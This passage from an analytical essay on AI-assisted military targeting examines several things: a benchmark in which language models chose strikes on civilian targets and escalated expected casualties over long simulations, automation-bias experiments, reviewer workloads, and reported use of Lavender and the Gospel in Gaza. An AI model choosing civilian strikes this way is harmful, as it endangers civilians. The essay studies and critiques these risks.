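LLaMA-3.1 chose significantly more strikes on civilian targets than Gemini-2.5. GPT-4o's average did not differ significantly from either. The models also did not differ significantly in strikes on dual-use targets, which can be lawful but require a careful assessment of the harm to civilians. Changing the region made little difference.

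The results can look very different depending on whether one counts actions or simulations. Each simulation had 252 actions, with six countries taking three actions per turn for 14 turns. Civilian strikes were about 1.4% of LLaMA-3.1's actions, but two-thirds of its simulations contained at least one. The share of actions may be closer to the risk for a planner who asks for one proposal, and the share of simulations to the risk for a headquarters that leaves a system running for two weeks.

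Drinkall also assigned each type of dual-use and civilian strike an expected number of civilian casualties, based on the average of three past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average for the strikes that the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A single-question test could miss this increase. Drinkall describes another 2025 study, by Mavi and colleagues, that gave models unlawful targeting orders and measured how often they refused. A model could do well on that test and still drift towards civilian targets over a long simulation without being ordered to attack them.

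The benchmark has serious limits, most of which Drinkall acknowledges. Offering strikes as half of the options may have encouraged the models to strike. The casualty values are rough, and there was no human comparison group, so we don't know how often officers would have chosen a civilian target from the same list. The models were playing governments and had no uncertain evidence to interpret. They were also general-purpose models not adapted for military use, and their makers have since released newer ones. The numbers are therefore a poor guide to what a headquarters would get from a model today. They are mainly useful as evidence that models can differ a lot under identical conditions, which is a good reason to repeat the test whenever a force changes models.

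### Could software make fewer mistakes than people?

People made mistakes long before Maven. Manson describes five people watching drone video all day and missing a lot. In one case she reports, American forces were about to strike when software detected a farmer crossing the field. The people watching took about 40 seconds to notice him, and they called off the strike in time. In another operation, software found someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had spotted.

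Software can help in this way even if it is worse than a person. Suppose a soldier misses 16% of the people in a field and the software misses 40%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.16 × 0.40, or about 6%. The benefit shrinks if the same fog or foliage hides people from both. Their false alarms also add up, but a false alarm usually causes a delay when the software is looking for civilians, whereas it can get someone killed when the software is looking for targets. The case for AI is therefore much stronger when it gives people reasons not to fire.

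Supporters make broader claims. Kraus recounts that after an American drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team wrote that the victims would have lived if AI had reached drone cameras sooner. Another said an algorithm would never have taken the shot in a case where American forces attacked their own side. Nobody can check either claim without running the software on the original footage. A Google engineer who opposed the project complained that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". The farmer's case is one specific answer to her, but it is an anecdote. Nobody has published how many farmers the software missed or how often it marked a farmer as a fighter.

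A fair comparison would use recorded footage in which investigators had already identified every object. Researchers would use the same footage to test rested analysts, analysts at the end of a long shift, the software alone, and analysts working with the software. They would count missed targets, missed civilians and false alarms separately, and report the results for each kind of weather and terrain. The footage would also have to include places that the developers had never used to train the software.

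A lower error rate would not prove that the software reduced civilian deaths, because the software may also increase the number of strikes. Suppose the number of proposals rose from 1,000 to 5,000 a day, as Maven's capacity did with language models, according to GZERO Media (2026). Even if the share of wrong proposals fell from 10% to 5%, their number would rise from 100 to 250 a day. Whether more civilians died would depend on how many of the wrong proposals people caught and how many strikes commanders would have ordered without the software. Researchers would need to know the number of strikes and the civilian harm from each, as well as the software's error rate.

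### Error rates that are not public

The Pentagon hasn't published Maven's current sensitivity and false-alarm rate for each kind of object, the share of its proposals that officers reject, or the share of approved targets that later turn out to be wrong. It also hasn't published how often language models mistranslated, left out or invented something during the Iran war. Ukrainian officials give a weekly number of detections for Avengers, but public accounts don't include how many were wrong. Israeli intelligence officers gave journalists an error rate for Lavender, a system that rates people in Gaza as suspected militants, but outsiders can't check it against the underlying records.

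Secrecy explains part of this. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Keeping some of the figures secret is legitimate, since an enemy who knew the software failed in snow would move in snow. That reason is weaker for an overall figure, such as the share of last year's strikes that hit the wrong object, because it wouldn't help an enemy hide.

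The armed forces themselves may not know some of the figures. A report in The Republic of Agora (2025) found that the US Defense Department had done only limited work to identify and understand AI errors systematically, and that it needed tools to assure accuracy in the field. Such errors are hard to count in a war. Usually nobody examines the thousands of objects that the software didn't flag, so its sensitivity is unknown. The positive predictive value is easier to estimate, but only if someone investigates what the flagged objects were.

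Maven collects what looks like this information. Its users can validate the labels that AI has attached to objects, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. But a count of accepted labels only measures how often users agreed with the AI, and users can agree with a wrong label, as Major Pratt would have done with the onions. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If the military treated each of those clicks as a correct identification, the software would appear more accurate the less carefully people checked it.

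A better estimate would come from investigating a random sample of strikes afterwards, using evidence that was not used in the original decision. This requires investigators, but Military Times, citing Politico, reported in March 2026 that the US defense secretary had cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

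## How people respond to machine advice

An officer who accepts a wrong label may have studied the video and misread it, or may never have opened it because the software had already given an answer. The second mistake is an example of automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for information themselves.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An officer makes an error of commission by approving a strike on a truck full of onions because the software misidentified it as a weapons transport. An error of omission is a failure to act because the software gave no warning. If a program meant to flag civilians near a target misses a family behind a barn, an officer who relies on its alerts won't look for them. Such errors are especially dangerous with a human on the loop, because the strike goes ahead unless the supervisor steps in. *Beyond Killer Robots*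 (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites research suggesting that people who monitor a machine may become less aware of the situation and find it harder to intervene.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) notes that people distrust a system more after it has failed, even if it is normally very reliable. If Major Holm's staff catch the software mistaking onions for rockets, they might ignore its correct warning the next day that people are in the barn. In 1988, for example, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes rejected correct computer output before shooting down an Iranian airliner, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

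Changing one's mind on a machine's advice can be sensible. Suppose an officer identifies 70% of trucks correctly, the software identifies 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. When they disagree about whether a truck is military, the software will be right 79% of the time, so the officer should usually accept its answer. If the software is right only half the time, the officer will be right in 70% of the disagreements and should usually keep their own answer. Researchers therefore can't distinguish sensible trust from automation bias by counting only how often people change their answers.

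### Why good software gets less checking

Checking a system's output takes effort, and when the software is good, the check almost always confirms the output. An officer who has opened the raw video two hundred times and found the label correct every time will be tempted to skip the next check. In a 2016 review quoted by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera report that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues take this to mean that higher accuracy makes the bias more likely. The finding is slightly narrower because it compares consistently high accuracy with varying accuracy, and the periods of lower accuracy may be part of what keeps people alert.

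More accurate software can make the final result worse if officers check its proposals less carefully. Suppose that 95% of 1,000 proposals are right and officers catch 60% of the mistakes, so 20 of the 50 mistakes get through. An update raises the accuracy to 97%, but the officers relax and catch only 20% of the mistakes, so 24 of the 30 get through. If accuracy rises to 99%, at most 10 mistakes can get through, even if nobody checks anything. A large enough improvement therefore makes up for the lost vigilance, but a force can't assume that its officers will keep catching the same share of mistakes.

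The remaining mistakes may also be harder to notice. Kahn and colleagues observe that AI errors are often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. An officer would probably question a blank screen but might accept a wrong label, because it looks just like a correct one.

People can learn how far to trust a machine if they find out when it was wrong. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes an experiment in which participants used a machine's advice to sort production-line items into faulty and sound, then learned whether each item was faulty. In studies of this kind, people trusted accurate machines more than inaccurate ones. Officers who approve strikes often never learn whether the advice was right, because a burnt-out truck doesn't show who was driving it. A month without a known mistake will probably increase their trust, whether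 the software was right or nobody investigated.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults. Participants had to use features such as the shape of the tail and wing tips to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right.

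Ten test rounds followed, five easier and five harder. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft, and some of its features were partly or completely hidden. After most answers, they received advice from a "team member", which was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. They randomly assigned the adviser, the description and whether the advice was correct. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

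People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so more often on a human's advice than on an algorithm's when the adviser was fully trained, but the reverse was true when the adviser was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an analyst prone to human error.

The researchers also scored each participant's background in AI on knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had an estimated 20% chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for those in the middle and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with some experience trust it too much, and people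 with a lot of experience know when to question it.

The right-hand end of this curve is less certain because few participants had a strong background in AI. Only 25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. The low switching rate there also doesn't prove good judgement, since the most experienced people switched even less than the beginners, whom Horowitz and Kahn regard as averse to AI. Their accuracy results are better evidence of good judgement. Among participants who had done badly when practising and had little AI background, only about half of the changes prompted by an algorithm turned a wrong answer into a right one, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most background.

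People's confidence in their own ability also affected how often they changed their answers after AI advice. Participants who had identified all five practice aircraft correctly changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got them all wrong. This is reasonable, because someone who is good at a task has less to gain from advice.

Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the public by arguing that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from anyone else. But their next study found that future officers did behave differently.

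### The cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task, with the same 10- and 7-second limits, to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who become army officers when they graduate. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers thought cadets might defer to machines more than civilians, because they expect to fight at high speed and know their own limits, or less, because West Point teaches them about AI and its use in war.

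| Measure | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed their answer, share of all rounds with advice | 23% | 14% |
| Average switching rate in the paper's text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| "Rejected" right AI advice, easier rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong, easier rounds | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The first two rows both measure how often people changed their answers after advice from an algorithm or a human. The first row comes from the paper's summary statistics and the second from its comparison of the cadets with the public. The figures in the second row are only about half as high, and Kahn and colleagues don't explain why. Including the rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch, would lower the first row's figures only to about 20% and 12%. In both rows, the cadets changed their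 answers roughly 40% less often than the public.

The other rows cover AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The 9.0% and 3.9% appear to be shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right. The last row is a better guide to how people respond when a machine is wrong, because it counts only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI, and attitudes to AI.

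Kahn and colleagues treat the fourth row as a measure of algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice. That conclusion is doubtful because the measure records only that people kept their first answer, and it seems to include rounds in which they had already answered correctly and the AI agreed with them. The paper counts 516 rounds, close to the 520 or so expected if every easier round with AI advice were included (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in 44% of rounds). Many of the people counted as rejecting right advice had therefore probably already given the right answer.

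A machine's mistake can also get through when the person makes the same one. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, then out of 100 pieces of wrong advice, about 23 would have confirmed a mistake the cadet had already made, and in about 8 more cases the cadet would have abandoned a correct answer. Roughly 31 of the 100 mistakes would have gone uncorrected, although only 8 would count as automation bias. This is a rough estimate, and the true total is probably higher because the practice rounds had no time limit.

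Members of the public identified 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would give 50%. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice, so the cadets may have resisted it partly because they were better at the task. But the difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation.

A better understanding of AI is another possible explanation. The cadets scored much higher than the public on AI background and were more sceptical about AI's accuracy. Among the public, people who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. However, neither AI background nor attitudes to AI significantly predicted who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for whether someone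 was a cadet or a civilian, which weakens the idea that lessons about AI made the difference. West Point also selects its students, who may have been more careful than other people before they arrived. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the training was responsible.

The cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. By the measure in the second row, they switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was fully trained and 4.6% when it was still in training. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference. The public hardly distinguished between trained and untrained advisers. Kahn and colleagues reasonably see the cadets' behaviour as a sign of good calibration, or trusting a system about as much as it deserves.

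But the advice from "extensively tested" advisers was no more accurate, because the researchers had chosen at random whether it was right. The cadets had no way to know this, and a reassuring description nearly doubled how often they deferred to the advice. An officer who hears that a targeting system has passed its tests may respond the same way, even if the tests took place in clear weather and it is now snowing.

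The comparison between cadets and the public also has problems. The director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets to ask for volunteers, and fewer than half completed the survey, which earned them bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. The volunteers may have been unusually conscientious or interested in AI. The public sample came from nine countries and was 43% male, while the cadets were all at one American academy and 72% male.

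The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter much because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. Their argument is convincing for the ability to recognise aircraft, but less so for the willingness to believe an algorithm, which the study set out to measure. By 2025, many young people had seen chatbots give false information, so civilians of the cadets' age might have been more sceptical too if they had been tested then.

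### A robot that disagreed at random

In the easier rounds, people could see the aircraft well enough to check the advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested what people do when they can't check. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

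Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence in it. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw. The robot had said that it could process images but could make mistakes. It did not analyse the pictures, and it disagreed at random in half of the 12 rounds. Participants never learned whether their answers were right. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction that a drone strike causes.

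The first experiment involved 135 university students, who worked with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or projected on a screen. The second involved 423 American adults online.

| | Students | Online adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
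| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After a disagreement with the robot, the online adults did worse than a coin toss. When the robot agreed, both groups almost always kept their answers, and their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. This is worrying for strike approvals, because the robot's agreement was random and gave no evidence that they were right. An officer who sees software confirm a first impression may likewise become more certain without better evidence.

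The robot's appearance made little difference, and its physical presence didn't matter to the students. In the online experiment, people changed their identifications in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that gave its verdict only in a text box, compared with 67.9% for a talking humanoid. Participants generally rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and those who thought it more intelligent gave way more often. They seem to have deferred because they believed it was competent, not just out of politeness.

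When the machine's advice differed from their answer, people were more likely to keep the answer if it was correct or they felt confident about it. They were also less likely to change their answer when they had identified civilians than when they had identified enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that in real decisions people might resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to hold back. That would give civilians some protection, though in the experiment the advice still influenced people who had identified civilians, only less.

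These reversal rates are far higher than the cadets' 8.3%, but they aren't directly comparable. Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, while the aircraft figure also includes rounds in which a person had already made the same mistake as the AI. If first answers were as accurate as they were in practice, wrong advice changed about 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the public's. That still leaves a large gap, most likely because the drone task was designed to leave people unsure, while participants in the easier aircraft rounds could compare the aircraft with a guide.

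Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets. It mostly tested memory, and a real targeting system that disagreed at random half the time would probably fail its first trial. We therefore can't infer from the results how often officers would accept a wrong strike proposal. The results do show that a serious warning about children being killed is not enough to make people resist a machine's advice when they have no other information to rely on.

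### Would a staff at war do as well?

Studies of serving officers have mostly measured their attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In this conjoint experiment, officers judged hypothetical systems whose features the researcher varied. They had more trust in AI for strategic decisions when it served non-lethal purposes, was precise, left people some control and was subject to international oversight. Lushenko also cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues, in which senior British officers based their attitudes on broadly similar considerations.

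Lushenko argues that his survey results contradict the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. The results do suggest that many officers have thought sensibly about AI. But the survey measured what officers said they would trust, and an officer could give careful answers in a classroom yet still approve a strike without scrutiny when the next proposal is due in forty seconds.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) also studied cadets' decisions, but after they had worked with an assistant for longer. For three months, 62 American cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an invented war.

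The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers. Of the 62 cadets, 30 changed their choice, and the share was almost the same whether the assistant was a robot (49%) or a human (48%). The assistant then advised protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

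This was a question of values with no correct answer, so a change of mind was not necessarily a mistake. The study also had no group of cadets who answered again without advice, and some people may change their answer just because they are asked twice. Still, the first recommendation was extreme, and it is striking that one written message could move so many people on such a serious question. The similar results for robot and human advisers also suggest that part of the problem is how people respond to advice from any source.

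The West Point results are encouraging because they suggest that people with military training don't automatically defer to a machine. The cadets usually kept a correct answer when the AI contradicted it, and they took account of how well tested the AI was supposed to be. If their training explains this, other forces could copy that training.

But the cadets worked under conditions that made it easier to resist bad advice. They had to identify each aircraft before they heard from the AI, so they had their own answer to defend. Pratt sees the label first and may never form an opinion about the truck. The cadets could also reject the advice without extra work, while Pratt has to telephone a colonel and write a justification. They worked alone, so they couldn't assume that another section had already checked. Kahn and colleagues add that a headquarters could instruct people, through its procedures,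 to trust an algorithm too much, and that even a well-calibrated officer might then approve a bad proposal.

Nobody's life was at stake in these experiments, and it is hard to say which way that affects the results. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose, so real officers might check more carefully. But in war a delay can also kill people. An officer whose own troops are under rocket fire may be afraid of rejecting a correct proposal, and following the machine's advice is a quick way to decide.

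The experiment also left out the two situations in which automation bias may be hardest to prevent. It could not detect errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. The cadets also never got used to a machine that was nearly always right, because about half of the advice was wrong. A targeting staff might see several hundred correct proposals before the first wrong one, but the cadets saw ten aircraft and typically finished the whole survey in 12 minutes. Their results therefore can't show how carefully they would check an aircraft after hundreds of others on a night shift.

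## How much time review needs and gets

Researchers gave the West Point cadets at most ten seconds for each aircraft. A headquarters may never have decided how long a check should take. The time available depends on how many proposals arrive and how many people share the work.

The calculation is the same as for a queue at a post office:

Workload = proposals per minute × minutes per check ÷ number of reviewers

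Reviewers can keep up while the workload is below 1. Above 1, either the backlog grows while proposals keep arriving at that rate, or the checks get shorter. Major Pratt gets a proposal every forty seconds, or 1.5 a minute. If he spent fourteen minutes on each, as Major Holm does, his workload would be 1.5 × 14 = 21. His headquarters would need 21 officers like Holm working without breaks, each with an analyst and a linguist. Avengers reportedly produces 71 detections an hour, so even one-minute checks would require more than one person.

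Proposals can wait a long time even when the workload is below 1, because they come in bursts. Suppose they reach Holm at random and each takes her exactly 14 minutes to check. At a workload of 0.5, a proposal waits 7 minutes on average before she opens it. At 0.9, it waits 63 minutes, although she still has six free minutes in an average hour. The truck could be gone by then, so her commander may press her to check faster even though she is keeping up.

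### A thousand targets in a day

Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 proposed targets in 24 hours, evenly spaced. A single reviewer would get one every 86 seconds. If each check took an hour, 42 people would have to be on duty at all times, or about 126 people over three shifts, before allowing for meals, illness or days off. With only 20 on duty, either 520 targets would remain unchecked at the end of the day or the average check would shrink to about 29 minutes.

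War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, applies the first of these figures to the 2026 war with Iran, where a thousand strikes in a day would leave roughly 86 seconds for each decision. This calculation holds only if one person makes all the decisions, one after another. Forty-two analysts could each spend an hour on a target, but a single commander approving every strike would still have only 86 seconds for each. Letting more junior officers approve strikes would allow more time for each decision, but the people deciding would have less experience.

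The example illustrates the scale of the problem and does not reconstruct the first day of the Iran war. American forces struck over 1,000 targets that day, but they worked from a long-standing Central Command list, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, so staff had prepared at least some of the targets well before the war. The pace also dropped quickly. Central Command reported a total of more than 1,250 targets for the first two days, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. Israel's 2024 campaign against Hezbollah in Lebanon slowed in a similar way, from 1,600 targets in the first 24 hours to 280 later, according to Airwars.

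Software suggested some of the targets in Iran. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a newspaper report that Maven proposed "hundreds" of them. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven. None of these figures measures how long anyone spent on a target.

A prepared target list lets staff do most of the checking before the war, when they have more time. But a target's record may be out of date by the time of the strike, as it apparently was for the school in Minab, so someone has to check again. If checking a recent image took five minutes, four people on duty around the clock could check a thousand targets a day, though getting the images might be harder than finding the staff.

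### What a shorter check lets through

The number of mistakes that get past review depends on three things:

Mistakes that pass = proposals × share that are wrong × share of mistakes that reviewers miss

Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the mistakes miss 10, while reviewers who catch 20% miss 40 with the same software. Now suppose faster software produces 5,000 proposals with the same error rate, and the reviewers, who have less time for each, catch 20% of the mistakes instead of 80%. They miss 200 mistakes, 20 times as many as before, though there are only five times as many proposals.

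The share of errors that reviewers catch probably doesn't fall steadily as checks get shorter. A minute may be enough to notice that a target is next to a hospital. Having a linguist listen to a call takes longer, and an officer without enough time for that has to skip it. Cutting a check from fifteen minutes to ten might therefore remove the only independent evidence, even if cutting one from two minutes to one might change little.

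The number of mistaken strikes also depends on what happens to proposals that nobody has checked. Suppose the reviewers have time to check only 500 of the 1,000 proposals properly, and catch 80% of the 25 mistakes among those 500. If the other 500 have to wait, 5 mistaken strikes go ahead. If they go ahead unchecked, their 25 mistakes bring the total to 30.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed public accounts of hurried review come from Israel's war in Gaza, which began after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. They concern two systems: the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which mainly proposes buildings and other physical objects as targets, and Lavender, which rates people.

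The Gospel searches a large store of intercepted messages, satellite images and social media data for things like tunnels and rockets. The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, reports that one algorithm looked for a particular fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. A former officer said the tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to a "target bank".

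Building this bank used to be slow. Analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said analysts had produced 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the new system generated 100 a day. That is 730 times the earlier rate. Brumfiel (2023) reports in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets there by mid-December 2023, although the Gospel did not necessarily propose all of them.

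*‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, was the first detailed account of the Lavender software. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said developers trained the software on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address or phone number could raise a person's score. Anyone who scored above a chosen threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the system flagged about 37,000 people.

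The army at first used Lavender only as an aid, according to these officers. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had flagged and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved Lavender's lists for general use, and officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked only that the target was a man, for example by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women.

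Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted an officer when a flagged man entered his family's home, so that aircraft could bomb it. The strike still required a check on expected civilian deaths. But two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army applied a fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, instead of weighing each case.

The 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly flagged on a list of 37,000, but the true number could be quite different. The sample measured the share of flagged people who were correctly identified at one threshold, and the threshold changed over time. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the system then flagged police and civil defence workers. Also, not everyone affiliated with Hamas fights for it. An officer who had worked with the developers said the training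 data included employees of Hamas's internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Including them would make the software more likely to flag civilians who used their phones in similar ways.

The 20-second check was to confirm that the target was male. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Checking the target's sex would not catch these mistakes, even with more time.

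### The denial and the second account

Israel's military (IDF, 2024) calls the reports false. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence and that appearing in it is not enough to make someone a target. According to the IDF, the Gospel suggests objects to an analyst, who must assess them independently. An authorised intelligence officer then has to approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also says it assesses expected civilian harm for each strike individually.

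Most of this describes what the rules require, while the officers described what people did, so both accounts could be partly true. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) also finds that the accounts differ but partly agree.

The IDF told the Guardian that it had no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", but three people told The Washington Post that Lavender gave people a score for exactly that. The denial is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture, a recording of which +972 Magazine obtained. In it, an Israeli officer described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, ranked them and applied a threshold.

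A Washington Post investigation published in December 2024 also casts doubt on parts of the first account. It describes a target centre where about 300 soldiers worked around the clock early in the war. Many of the analysts had to vet suggestions from the Gospel and Lavender, and vetting could take from three minutes to five hours. Kahn and colleagues cite this article in concluding that reports of checks lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect".

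That conclusion goes too far, because the same article supports much of the first account. Two people said the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender rating and cut this to one at the start of the war. Another said that at times the only confirmation required was that the target was male. A soldier described poorly trained troops in the Gaza division who attacked people without confirming the ratings. Most likely, review varied a great deal and some targets received almost none, though nobody outside the military knows how many.

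The dates are also uncertain. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two of the war, but the magazine also reports that Lavender's lists won general approval about two weeks into the war. If both are right, officers may have been able to bomb junior militants based on a 20-second check for only a short time. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but adds that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

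One intelligence officer defended the short checks, saying a wartime army has no time to build a case against every junior militant. The queue formula allows a rough test of this claim. If the 300 soldiers worked in three equal shifts, they supplied 2,400 hours of work a day, enough to spend an hour on each of 37,000 people in about fifteen days. Airwars calculates that Israel struck an average of 478 targets a day in the first 23 days. Divided among those targets, the 2,400 hours would allow about five hours of staff time for each.

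The real margin was smaller, since the soldiers had other duties and vetted more targets than the air force struck. The pace also varied, and an Israeli historian who interviewed soldiers and commanders put its peak at roughly two targets a minute. Still, a lack of reviewers doesn't seem to be enough to explain 20-second checks. Commanders had chosen a pace and a standard of proof that made such checks acceptable.

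This partly supports David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, who blamed any failures on people having "the wrong rules" and not on malfunctioning machines (quoted in The National, *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors*, 2024). But software that flags a man because he has his brother's old phone has also made a mistake, and the rules determined whether anyone would look for it.

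### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Armies also hope to do the same work with fewer people. The best-known evidence that they can comes from Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), which describes how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps adopted Maven. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell was reputed to be the most efficient in American military history, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

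The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American campaign group, makes clear in its description of Maven that the result comes from exercises and concerns efficiency. The result is good evidence that software can remove a lot of routine work. Without Maven, soldiers collected data, matched weapons to targets and sought permission largely by hand, and made mistakes.

But the comparison doesn't measure how many targets either group misidentified or how many bad proposals each would have caught. If both handled the same number of targets, the people using Maven had about 1% as many working hours per target. That is a clear improvement if the other group used the extra hours to copy coordinates and wait for phone calls, but a smaller one if they used some of those hours to examine the evidence.

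The corps wants to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Split among 20 people, these decisions would get 72 seconds each. Many may be minor, and the corps has a separate procedure for sensitive targets. Staff using the software could complete that procedure within two hours, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. Two hours could allow a careful check, but somebody first has to recognise that a target is sensitive. A farm truck that the software has labelled a weapons transport might never reach that procedure.

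### Can speed buy time for judgement?

Supporters of these systems argue that faster analysis leaves people more time to think. The IDF says its tools let staff concentrate on assessment, verification and decisions. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts.

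Suppose ten officers each work an eight-hour shift. Each target takes an hour of gathering information and twenty minutes of judgement, so each officer handles six a shift. New software then cuts the time spent gathering information to five minutes.

| What the force does | Targets per officer | Minutes to judge each target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the software | 6 | 20 |
| Keeps the same staff and number of targets | 6 | 75 |
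| Cuts the staff from ten to three | 20 | 19 |
| Keeps the staff but demands 40 targets from each | 40 | 7 |

The software saves 55 minutes per target in every case, but officers get more time for judgement only in the second row. The argument is therefore correct if the force keeps its reviewers and doesn't let the number of targets rise to match what the software can produce.

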